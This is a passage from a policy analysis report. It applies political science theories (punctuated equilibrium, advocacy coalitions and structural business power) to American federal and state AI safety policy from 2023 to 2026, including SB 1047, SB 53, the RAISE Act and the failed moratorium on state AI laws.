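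In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about AI 22 percent more than their average. The effect of congressional posting on public posting was about 2 percent. The estimated effect of public attention on congressional attention was 20 percent for innovation, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, but the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second method, which allows for delays and for the influence of the press, gave similar results.

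Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress only when it discusses AI in terms of the economy. The finding on innovation looks solid, but the finding on ethics is less certain. Members of Congress posted about AI ethics about twice a week, so an effect of 13 percent could be real but undetectable. Schiff acknowledges that people who post with a hashtag about AI are unlikely to represent the public.

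In his data, the share of Congress's posts on AI that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half over the three years, with little sign that the public drove the increase. The share that discussed competition grew from none to about a quarter. It is plausible that members took both subjects from experts, officials and one another, as they would in a subsystem, and that mass attention had little to do with either.

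All of this predates ChatGPT. The best available count for the years since is of bills in Congress. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the public administration researcher Heonuk Ha described his study of AI bills. He found few from before 2021 and 204 from 2021 to 2024 (113 in the House and 91 in the Senate), and thought ChatGPT had driven the surge. Democrats sponsored about 70 percent of them. Ha also estimated each bill's tone by counting positive and negative words in its official summary. More bills were positive than negative, and Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans'. The method is crude, because a short summary can miss what a bill would do, but the results don't support the idea that Congress had come to see AI mainly as a danger.

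Very few of the bills passed, as friction would predict, since a single member can introduce a bill but passing one takes a majority in both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's longer count showed the same pattern. Ha also compared the two branches, noting that presidents can move first but laws bind more strongly.

On the same podcast, Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist, described a study of 181 state AI bills up to 2022. States under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and all states were less likely to do so when inflation or unemployment rose. He found no evidence that states were copying one another, and thought legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem despite public talk of extinction. If there has been a cascade among the states, it came later, and the near-identical laws in California and New York suggest that copying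 has since begun.

A full test modeled on the crime example would compare press coverage, hearings and public concern about AI from 2022 on. Ha's count covers only bills, and Schiff's press data stop in 2019. The available evidence suggests that attention peaked in the first half of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. AI was a minor issue during the 2024 campaign and on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Public attention was therefore high when the government wrote its AI safety policy and much lower when it began to dismantle it, so the theory explains 2023 better than 2025.

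### The moratorium on state AI laws

The clearest test of friction and venue came in 2025, when Republicans tried to write the retreat into law. On 22 May the House passed, by a single vote, its version of a large tax and spending bill, which included a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

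The baseline explanation, a change of president, does not easily account for this result. Trump had been in office for five months, his party controlled both chambers, and the clause served the same aim as his January order on AI. He could revoke a predecessor's order alone, but could not get Congress to override the states. The baseline does distinguish between orders and laws, but it explains the difference only by the need for a vote.

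Friction, the theory's obvious answer, fits the details poorly. Supporters had chosen the easiest route through Congress by putting the clause in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. Friction usually means that rules or vetoes stop a proposal that otherwise has enough support to pass. No rule stopped this one, and when senators voted on it alone, almost none of them supported it.

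The theory's claims about attention and conflict fit better. In the House, the clause was a small part of a bill about taxes and spending, and few members would have rejected the whole bill over it. In the Senate, it became a separate issue with its own vote, and governors and state legislators of both parties had time to object. After these outsiders joined a dispute that a few people had been managing, the side that had been winning lost.

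Even so, the 99 to 1 margin overstates the opposition to the clause. Days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate. She then abandoned the deal and offered the amendment to remove the clause, and Cruz voted for it too. Once the clause was certain to fail, senators had nothing to gain by backing it, so the vote probably reflects a wish to join the winning side as much as settled views.

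The White House then looked for other venues. Trump's December task force for challenging state AI laws in court is venue shopping almost exactly as Baumgartner and Jones describe it. State legislatures remained open to supporters of AI regulation throughout, and the Senate's vote left them free to keep passing AI laws.

### Whether there was an equilibrium to punctuate

Critics could object that the theory explains how stable policy monopolies break down, and that American AI safety policy was too new to have one. Schiff still described AI policy as being at a "nascent stage" in 2022, and the US testing institute was just over a year old when Trump took office.

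The best reply is to look at a longer period. Schiff studied 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020, under Obama and Trump. Statements about ethics were common, especially in general declarations of purpose. But most of the events and statistics cited concerned the economy or international rivalry, and most of the proposed measures were conventional: more research money, wider access to data, a larger technical workforce and military uses of AI. Broad ethical statements often led to no specific proposal. Privacy and trust did better than inequality or human rights, partly because agencies could treat them as technical problems and present the solutions as ways to increase adoption.

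On this view, the equilibrium was a federal policy of promoting AI while relying on voluntary standards. Biden's order interrupted it in 2023, and the retreat restored it. The retreat also revived the language of Trump's 2019 order, which supports this reading.

The theory has difficulty explaining a reversal as fast as fifteen months, because it expects the institutions created in a burst of attention to survive. Baumgartner and his co-authors also find that governments take up new issues more abruptly than they drop old ones, with extreme increases in attention more common than extreme decreases. They attribute the slow exits to sunk costs, long-term budgets and bureaucratic inertia.

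But the parts of Biden's policy that ended differ from those that survived in roughly the way this argument implies. The testing institute survived and had staff, a budget and agreements with companies, while the company reports that ended had no permanent programme or large group of beneficiaries. If the reporting rule had been in force for five years, with staff and firms used to it, the theory would predict a slower and more partial retreat.

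This reply defends the theory by changing what it has to explain. If 2025 was a return to normal, the event that most needs explaining is the burst of 2023, which the theory explains fairly well. It explains less well why the return brought a new policy on security and international competition that went well beyond the old one. The new policy image of AI matters more to that question than the length of the interruption.

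### Change in the venue with the least friction

A second objection is that, if friction makes change rare but large, the sharpest changes should come from institutions where acting is hard. In the 2025 retreat, they came from the White House, where the president could act with one signature. Congress, where friction is far greater, passed no law to undo AI safety policy and voted down the one major attempt.

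Friction predicts how often an institution makes extreme changes across many issues, not how far it will go on any one of them. A strong enough signal can produce a large change in any institution. In the invented example, the White House reverses in period 8 because the pressure has changed direction, while Congress does not act. Friction explains less about the revocation than about the conditions that made it possible. Congress's inaction left the policy under White House control, and an institution that can easily adopt a policy can also easily drop it.

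Besides friction, the theory explains sudden change through cascades, in which people copy one another or join a trend because it is growing. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, a study of the media and parliament in Belgium, Walgrave and Vliegenthart found that friction and cascades each contribute independently to the punctuated pattern. News coverage is also punctuated in all three countries that Baumgartner and colleagues compared, even though editors can change the subject with almost no difficulty. If cascades can cause sudden change where friction is low, they might explain why American executive orders are as punctuated as laws.

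Cascades also extend the theory to the British and European steps of 2025, which the baseline barely covers. Governments may have been following a shift among their peers, but the timing would look much the same if they had been responding to American pressure. Telling imitation from pressure would require evidence of what officials in London and Brussels were reading and whom they were talking to.

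British evidence also counts against the theory here. Peter John and Will Jennings, whose 2008 findings Baumgartner and colleagues report, looked at the 27 largest shifts in priorities in the Queen's speech, which sets out the British government's plans for the coming year. Only six came in the first year of a new government. New governments are uncommon, so six may still be more than their share, but the finding suggests that most large shifts of attention happen while the same people stay in power. The American reversal began on the day the presidency changed hands, which the baseline predicts and punctuated equilibrium only allows.

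## Advocacy coalitions and the fight over state and federal rules

The advocacy coalition framework gives elections a clearer role than punctuated equilibrium theory does. Its central claim is that policy reflects the winning coalition's beliefs (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012), so a change of president matters when it moves authority from one coalition to another.

Two American political scientists, Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. They wanted to explain long disputes that involve several levels of government and in which people disagree about goals as well as technical facts. Their early cases came mostly from American energy and environmental policy. Other researchers have since applied the framework to Swiss drug policy, smoking rules in Japan and university reform in Mozambique. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and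 Weible, 2025) collects eleven more case studies.

### Beliefs and resources

Sabatier and Christopher Weible set out the framework in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007). Like Baumgartner and Jones, they start from the policy subsystem. They add researchers and specialist journalists to the usual list of officials and interest groups, and assume that all these people want to turn their beliefs into policy.

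Those beliefs have three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how to rank liberty against equality or markets against government, which people mostly acquire in childhood and seldom change. Policy core beliefs apply these values to a whole subsystem, including how serious a problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and how far government should intervene. Secondary beliefs concern details such as the rules of one programme or conditions in one place. At Lake Tahoe, people who disagreed about whether to develop or preserve the land could still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion was severe.

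In AI policy, the view that developers can't be left to judge the dangers of their own models would be a policy core belief. Whether a company should report an accident within three days or fifteen is a secondary matter. Deep core beliefs do not settle every policy question. For example, some conservatives who generally prefer markets accept extensive regulation of water pollution.

Sabatier takes his account of how people think from social psychology. People filter new information through their existing beliefs, and they feel losses more strongly than gains. They therefore tend to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they really are, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift". This shift pushes people towards their allies and makes compromise harder.

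An advocacy coalition is a group of people from different organisations who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a meaningful degree. Coordination can mean carrying out a joint plan, or just watching what allies do and responding in a way that helps them. Most subsystems have two to five coalitions, and one usually dominates. Sabatier lists six resources that coalitions compete for. The AI policy examples in the table are this report's own.

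| Resource | What it does for a coalition | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Puts allies where they can make decisions | Trump made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and crypto |
| Public opinion | Helps elect supporters and sway officials | Pew's 2023 finding that most Republicans worried more about too little regulation of chatbots than too much |
| Information | Wins arguments and holds allies together | Results from the government testing institutes |
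| Supporters who can be mobilised | Replace money in campaigns and protests | Unions that backed California's SB 1047 |
| Money | Buys research, advertising and access | Election committees funded by AI investors and companies |
| Skilful leadership | Attracts other resources and uses them well | Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53 |

Sabatier treats formal authority as a mark of dominance because a dominant coalition has more members in office than its rivals. Authority is also the resource that an election can transfer in a day. The balance of the other five resources between the coalitions changed much less on 20 January 2025.

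### Four routes to policy change

Sabatier and Weible describe four ways major change can come about. An external shock starts outside the subsystem, such as a recession, a change in public opinion, a new government or a decision in another policy area. It can put a minority coalition in charge by shifting resources between coalitions or by opening or closing venues. An internal shock is a disaster within the subsystem, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It damages the dominant coalition's confidence more than an external shock does, because it calls that coalition's own policies into question.

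The third route is learning, which Sabatier defines as lasting changes in thought or intention that result from experience or new information. It may take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. Finally, rival coalitions may negotiate. The main condition is a "hurting stalemate", in which every party finds the status quo unacceptable. Sabatier lists eight other conditions, including a neutral leader, representation of all the important groups and few attractive alternatives to a deal.

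The framework's clearest prediction about the retreat comes from its fourth hypothesis, which its founders revised in 1993. According to this hypothesis, the core of a government programme will not change significantly while the coalition that created it holds power in that jurisdiction, "except when the change is imposed by a hierarchically superior jurisdiction". Under a companion hypothesis, an external shock is necessary but not sufficient for the core to change. The 2007 chapter weakens this requirement by adding internal shocks and negotiated agreements as other routes to change.

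Under the fourth hypothesis, federal AI safety policy can fall once its supporters lose the White House, but state AI laws should survive wherever the people who passed them still govern, unless the federal government overrides them. The baseline explanation also predicts the federal decline, but its only reason for state laws to survive is that a president cannot revoke them.

### The coalitions in American AI policy

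Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) applied the framework to the Biden years in research presented at a conference in Bologna. They distinguish libertarian "innovation regulationists", who favour minimal regulation, from "ethical regulationists", who want stricter controls. They conclude that the first coalition steered American policy towards limited regulation, and that this explains why the country hesitated to adopt comprehensive rules.

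If the lighter-touch coalition was already ahead before Trump won, then Biden's order was a partial victory for the weaker side, and the stronger side reversed it in the 2025 retreat. This reading fits Congress's failure to pass a broad AI law under Biden, and a reporting duty that covered at most fifteen companies. The advocacy coalition framework's usual account, in which a shock replaces one dominant coalition with another, fits less well. Control of the White House changed in 2025, but the balance of power across the whole policy subsystem may have changed much less.

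Judging by their public positions, the lighter-touch side includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute, Senator Ted Cruz and Sacks. The other side includes the AI Now Institute, several unions, Wiener and many safety researchers. This second group is not fully united. The AI Now Institute is mainly concerned with the power of AI companies and the harms they already cause, and it distrusts much of what is called safety. Researchers who worry about catastrophic accidents have often worked closely with the same companies. Sabatier describes a similar division in California, where commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine reserves but disagreed about what was causing the problem, and formed separate groups within one coalition.

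Several prominent people and firms also broke with their usual allies. Elon Musk publicly backed SB 1047 in August 2024 and then joined an administration that was dismantling federal safety rules. Nancy Pelosi and other Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill, which a Democrat had written. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican, led the final move against the proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The different levels of belief help explain her position, since a Republican can want light regulation of AI as a policy core belief and also hold, more deeply, that Washington should not override the states.

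### Why early AI laws had support from both parties

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) give the best evidence on how the parties came to divide, combining a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

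The two parties largely agreed on general questions. Sixty-five percent of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-three percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. But the sample had only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a standard significance test could miss a gap of up to about 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

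Partisan differences appeared when the questions turned to the role of government. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, against 38 percent of Republicans. Republican support for expanding the government's own AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower, and Republicans ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

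The four case studies show how sponsors kept these differences from deciding the vote:

- Idaho passed a law in 2019 on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that any such bias existed, the Republican sponsor reduced the bill to a demand for transparency, and it passed unanimously.
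- Illinois required employers in 2019 to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, with support from both parties. In 2021 an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.
- Colorado regulated the use of AI in insurance in 2021 on a party-line vote. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups on the other, and no academics appeared.
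- Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools and policing in 2022, with some Republican support. Six academics testified, all in favour, and only two industry witnesses opposed the bill.

Idaho also shows that businesses can want regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft the bill because software that led judges to release more people threatened its members' income.

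Jacobson and colleagues call the sponsors' method "subsystem shopping", which means attaching an issue to a policy area with friendlier politics. It differs from venue shopping, which means looking for a friendlier institution. Idaho's sponsor presented his bill as a matter of government technology instead of criminal justice. In Colorado, combining schools with policing helped weaken the party divisions that usually surround policing.

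They give several reasons why agreement between the parties became harder. AI became tied to issues the parties already owned, developers began to lobby in a more coordinated way, and legislators moved from requiring notices to considering stronger rules, which they had never agreed on. The early agreement may have been what the paper calls a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could support a notice requirement because it implicitly approved the use of AI, and Democrats could support it as a first step. This account is persuasive for 2019 to 2022, but the evidence on the later split is thinner because the survey and cases end in 2022 and none of the four laws concerned frontier models.

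The mechanism still helps explain the retreat. Biden's order combined safety testing with civil rights and equity, the combination most likely to trigger the party divisions that Idaho's sponsor had avoided. The Stimson Center's view that Trump's officials objected mainly to the order's diversity provisions fits this pattern. The comparison and its extension to California are this report's inferences.

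### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In February 2024, Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes its main duties. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, write a safety and security protocol, hire independent auditors every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.

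The bill went through ten major revisions. Legislators removed a proposed state division for frontier models and rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers, and they narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Chun and colleagues found that large corporations, leading researchers and politicians of both parties were each roughly split over the bill. The framework predicts that coalitions will divide such groups by belief, and these groups did divide.

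Company positions were also less clear than lists of supporters and opponents suggest, and Anthropic's was the hardest to classify. In July 2024 the company told legislators it would support SB 1047 if they amended it, and asked them to focus on penalties after harm instead of enforcement beforehand. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he said he was not certain and did not endorse it.

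OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow progress. Meta wrote that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because developers could be liable for what others did with the models. Google also objected in writing.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He asked a group of experts to advise what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill, was one of the group's leaders.

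The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and that companies report harmful incidents. Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, that January, and he rewrote it around these ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic had endorsed it three weeks earlier. OpenAI asked Newsom in an August letter to have California treat developers as compliant if they had joined a federal testing agreement or the EU's code of practice, but it neither endorsed the bill nor opposed it outright.

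New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The table compares the three measures in their final form.

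| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Prevent critical harm and follow a safety protocol | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
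| Maximum fine | A share of the model's training cost: 10 percent, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The framework's third hypothesis, that people will give up secondary positions before they admit weaknesses in their policy core, fits this sequence well. Wiener gave up audits, the shutdown requirement and large fines, but kept the belief that the state should put binding safety duties on frontier developers. The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 also resembles one in Idaho, where the sponsor dropped a requirement to prove that a system was safe from bias but kept a requirement to disclose how it worked.

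The veto is harder to explain, because Newsom's party controlled California throughout and no election changed the state government between his veto and his signature. The framework's most useful idea here is the "policy broker", someone who seeks a workable compromise between coalitions. Newsom fits that description better than he fits either coalition. He had reason to keep the support of the state's AI companies and to show that California would act where the federal government would not.

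### Committees for the next election

By the summer of 2025, both coalitions were preparing to spend money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a network launched that August with pledges of more than $100 million. Its main component is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The network supports a single national framework for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Meta also set up committees, including one for California.

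Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started a rival group, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an organisation linked to Public First.

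In Sabatier's terms, these committees turn money into formal authority. They are also some of the best evidence that the coalitions coordinate, because donors and strategists must agree on whom to support. It can still be unclear who belongs to a coalition. Brockman gave as an individual, while OpenAI spoke favourably of the RAISE Act after Hochul signed the amended version.

Another of the framework's hypotheses helps explain the gap. Leaders of groups organised around a cause are, on this hypothesis, more constrained in the positions they can take than leaders of groups organised around material interests. A company can accept one state's disclosure law and still want Congress to replace all such laws. An organisation whose members joined to fight for strict AI rules would find that position much harder to explain to them.

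### The order against state AI laws

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 is the best available test of the clause about higher jurisdictions. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband funding. He also asked federal regulators to consider national standards that might override state rules, and told his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

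None of this repealed a state law. As Chun and colleagues note, Article VI of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president's instruction to his own officials is not enough to override a California or New York statute. That normally takes an act of Congress, a valid regulation under one, or a court ruling that the state law violates the Constitution. The December order sought all three. The federal government, the higher jurisdiction, had not yet imposed a change, so the hypothesis predicts that California and New York would keep their laws.

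Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, which supports the prediction, but she weakened the bill first, which makes the evidence less clear. The amendments brought the bill closer to California's existing law, which suggests she wanted the states' rules to be consistent. She may also have wanted to give the federal task force less to attack, or she may have been responding to company lobbying. The timing fits all three explanations.

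Colorado is a harder case for the framework. Its legislature passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, then voted in August 2025 to postpone the law's start from February to June 2026. Democrats still controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and no higher jurisdiction had forced the delay. A defender of the framework would call the start date a secondary matter, which a dominant coalition can change without giving up its core beliefs. That is a reasonable explanation for a delay, but it would not explain a decision to drop the law's central duties.

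Trump's choice of targets supports Jacobson and colleagues' account of what divides the parties. In the order's preamble, he criticises Colorado's law by name, claiming that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could force models to produce false results. He also tells the advisers drafting the federal law not to propose overriding state child safety rules. Discrimination law divided legislators in Illinois and Colorado, while protecting children has strong support among Republicans.

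The clause about higher jurisdictions also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. It is consistent with the state laws surviving, because their coalitions kept power, and also with a court or Congress overturning them, because a higher jurisdiction imposed the change. It would count against the hypothesis if a state abandoned the core of its own law while the same coalition governed and nobody compelled it. Even then, people could dispute whether a threat to withhold broadband money counted as compulsion.

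### The election and DeepSeek as shocks

Sabatier lists a change in the governing coalition among the standard external shocks, and the 2024 election fits that description closely. AI was a minor campaign issue, so the result came from outside the AI subsystem. But it gave formal authority over federal AI policy to the opponents of Biden's order, who had already put its repeal in their platform. The framework explains how policy could change so much even though few people inside the subsystem had changed their minds.

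Democrats kept control of the state governments in California and New York through the national election, and both states passed frontier AI laws the following year while federal policy moved in the opposite direction. The fourth hypothesis predicts this difference, which would be hard to explain with a theory based on a national mood.

DeepSeek is a less convincing shock. The Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 performed close to the best American reasoning models, and DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, excluding earlier research and the cost of its chips. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

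DeepSeek could not have caused the first and most important steps. Republicans had promised the revocation in July 2024, Trump carried it out on the day of the release, and he signed his replacement order four days before the market fell. DeepSeek could have influenced only later steps, such as the tone of the Paris summit in February or the action plan in July. An effect on those steps is plausible but hard to separate from the new administration's existing plans.

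The reaction to DeepSeek also shows how the same event can strengthen opposite beliefs. Opponents of regulation took R1 as proof that China was close behind and the United States could not risk slowing its companies down. Amodei argued in an essay that January that R1 made controls on chip exports to China more important. Safety advocates could point out that a Chinese company had released a powerful model for anyone to download. People mostly found support for what they already wanted, as one would expect from Sabatier's account of perceptual filters.

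DeepSeek's release did challenge one technical assumption shared by Biden's order and SB 1047, that training compute is a good guide to which models are dangerous. Its model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had raised the same problem four months earlier when he vetoed SB 1047. But how to set a threshold is a secondary question, and SB 53 kept 10²⁶ while adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

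### Whether evidence changed anyone's mind

According to the framework, learning between coalitions is most likely when the conflict is moderate, both sides have the technical skill to argue about it, and good quantitative data exist. Sabatier also recommends a forum that is governed by professional norms and prestigious enough to make experts from rival coalitions take part.

AI safety met few of these conditions in 2025. The most serious harms under discussion had not happened, so nobody could count them. Existing tests measure what a model can do, but people who agree about a result can still disagree about what it implies for public safety. In early 2025, the federal government was also reviewing the work of the institute best placed to produce shared evidence.

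California's expert group came closest to the kind of forum Sabatier described. Its leaders included a critic of SB 1047. It published a draft for comment in March, and said in its final report that evidence of risks from biological and other weapons had grown since the draft. Its recommendations then became law. Yet there is little sign that the companies or think tanks opposed to SB 1047 changed their basic views. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, and Andreessen Horowitz later financed a campaign against state laws.

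One of the framework's hypotheses is that technical information can change policy by altering the views of policy brokers, even when it leaves the opposing coalition unmoved. This may have happened with Newsom, who had commissioned the evidence himself and whose decision changed between 2024 and 2025. He may also have accepted SB 53 because it required much less of companies, and the public record isn't enough to separate the two reasons cleanly.

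Federal policy in 2025 offers no comparable example. Trump and his advisers had settled their position before taking office and did not claim that new findings about model safety had prompted the revocation. The framework explains the federal change almost entirely by who held power.

A negotiated settlement was no closer. In the obvious bargain, industry would get one national standard that overrode state laws, and safety advocates would get binding federal duties in return. Both sides disliked the status quo, but they were not in a hurting stalemate, because industry could still try the courts, the White House and the next election, and its opponents could still pass state laws. Sabatier's conditions suggest that serious bargaining would begin only after some of those options had closed.

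### A framework for disputes a decade old

The strongest theoretical objection is that AI safety policy was too young for the framework. Sabatier says the framework concerns policy change over a decade or more, and distinguishes mature subsystems from "nascent" ones. A mature subsystem has participants who see themselves as a community with shared expertise, and agencies, interest groups and research institutions that have long had units specialising in the topic. In 2025, US AISI was just over a year old, and the public argument about frontier models was about two years old.

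Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation*, a Leiden master's thesis on the EU's AI Act, notes that Sabatier designed the advocacy coalition framework for long-running subsystems, and so uses it to sort beliefs rather than to explain cause. In submissions to a 2020 European consultation, he finds clusters of belief that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Proposals phrased as specific duties and oversight arrangements survived into the final law better than broad ethical or strategic claims. The clusters are some evidence that groups with shared beliefs existed in AI policy by 2020, but not that their members coordinated.

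Ingold, Fischer and Cairney (2017), in *Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems*, studied disputes over fracking in Switzerland and Britain. They write that people in new subsystems are unsure what others believe and so find it hard to identify allies and opponents. Garic (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, reviews explanations of how coalitions then form. In these explanations, people draw on shared deep core beliefs, earlier collaboration, and cues from influential figures and scientists, and loose groupings gradually become distinct coalitions.

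This describes American AI policy in 2024 better than the standard version of the framework does. It accounts for Musk's support for SB 1047, Anthropic's conditional letters and the Democrats who opposed a Democratic bill. By late 2025 the sides were easier to tell apart, with rival committees funding rival candidates. On this account, though, the framework's prediction that alliances stay stable over a decade cannot yet be applied, and it is too early to claim that the coalitions of 2025 will last.

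Another reply is that the subsystem formed earlier. Congress's AI caucuses date from 2017 and 2019, and states began regulating particular uses of AI in 2019. Sabatier describes the water policy of one California creek as in transition between nascent and mature when its interest groups and research bodies were five to eight years old. By that standard, American AI policy as a whole had reached the same stage by 2025, but policy on frontier models, the part that the federal government reversed, had not.

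The age of the subsystem matters least for the claim about power. A coalition with less than ten years of shared history can lose when its opponents take office, but it may need that long to build the agencies, expertise and allies in both parties that would reduce the harm from losing office.

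## The structural power of the AI industry

The advocacy coalition framework treats AI companies as competing with unions, researchers and campaigners for authority, money and public support. Theories of structural power hold that business has an advantage the others lack, because governments depend on companies' decisions to build, hire and invest. Officials may therefore give business what it wants before anyone asks.

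### Structural and instrumental power

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that executives in a market economy make decisions about jobs, prices and growth that affect the public as much as most laws do. A government can forbid a company to build a factory but can't normally order it to build one, so officials have to offer inducements. In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom added that the penalty for displeasing business is automatic. A company that expects a new rule to cut its profits invests less, without meaning to punish anyone, and politicians lose votes when jobs disappear.

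Fred Block, an American sociologist, reached a similar conclusion in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977). He wanted to explain why governments protect capitalism even though capitalists don't run them and often disagree with one another. He argued that officials need a healthy economy to raise tax revenue and keep public support, and that the economy depends on "business confidence", which each investor judges separately. In a war or a deep depression, he argued, officials worry less about business confidence and can impose rules that investors dislike.

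Instrumental power is influence that people exert deliberately, through lobbying, donations, personal access or appointments. In practice it is hard to separate from structural power, because a lobbyist's best argument is often a warning that investment will fall, and a concession that nobody requested leaves little evidence.

In a 2002 article on the origins of the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue that structural power varies with how easily companies can leave a jurisdiction. Early in the twentieth century the states made most social policy, and each feared losing employers to its neighbours. When the Depression moved those decisions to Washington, business lost much of its influence, because companies could not leave the country as easily as they could leave a state. Hacker and Pierson describe structural power as a signal from which officials can learn that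 investors are unhappy, but not what to do about it. They also warn against treating a company's support for a law as proof that it got what it wanted, since the company may have backed the law to avoid something worse.

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that the power of business depends on public attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters were paying no attention, because politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Their advantage shrank once the public began to care.

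None of these scholars was writing about AI safety. Applied to the retreat, their argument has four steps:

- Officials need economic growth to win elections and pay for government.
- AI companies supply a large part of American growth.
- Officials expect safety rules to reduce that investment or send it elsewhere.
- They therefore drop or weaken the rules without waiting for companies to ask.

### How much growth depends on AI

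David Sacks stated the first two steps himself, in remarks that clearly illustrate Lindblom's argument. In November 2025, when he was Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards", as Asianet Newsable reported. In May 2026, after leaving that job, he wrote that AI had supplied 75 percent of first-quarter growth and that halting its progress would amount to halting the economy. According to Fortune (2026), he accepted that AI might not be popular in the polls, "but economic growth is".

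The November warning relied on a Wall Street Journal article. According to FutureParty's newsletter *AI Investment Is Propping Up The Economy*, the article found that AI accounted for half of the growth in US output. The figure is a share of growth in the first part of 2025, not of the whole economy, although Asianet's page confuses the two.

A share of growth is also an unstable number, because it is a ratio:

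AI's share of growth = AI's contribution to growth ÷ total growth

If the economy grows by 2 percent and AI contributes one percentage point of that, AI's share of growth is 50 percent. If other industries weaken and growth falls to 1.33 percent, AI's share rises to 75 percent, even though AI companies are spending no more than in the first case. The share also depends on imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. A company that buys $100 of equipment, $60 of it from abroad, adds only $40 to American output.

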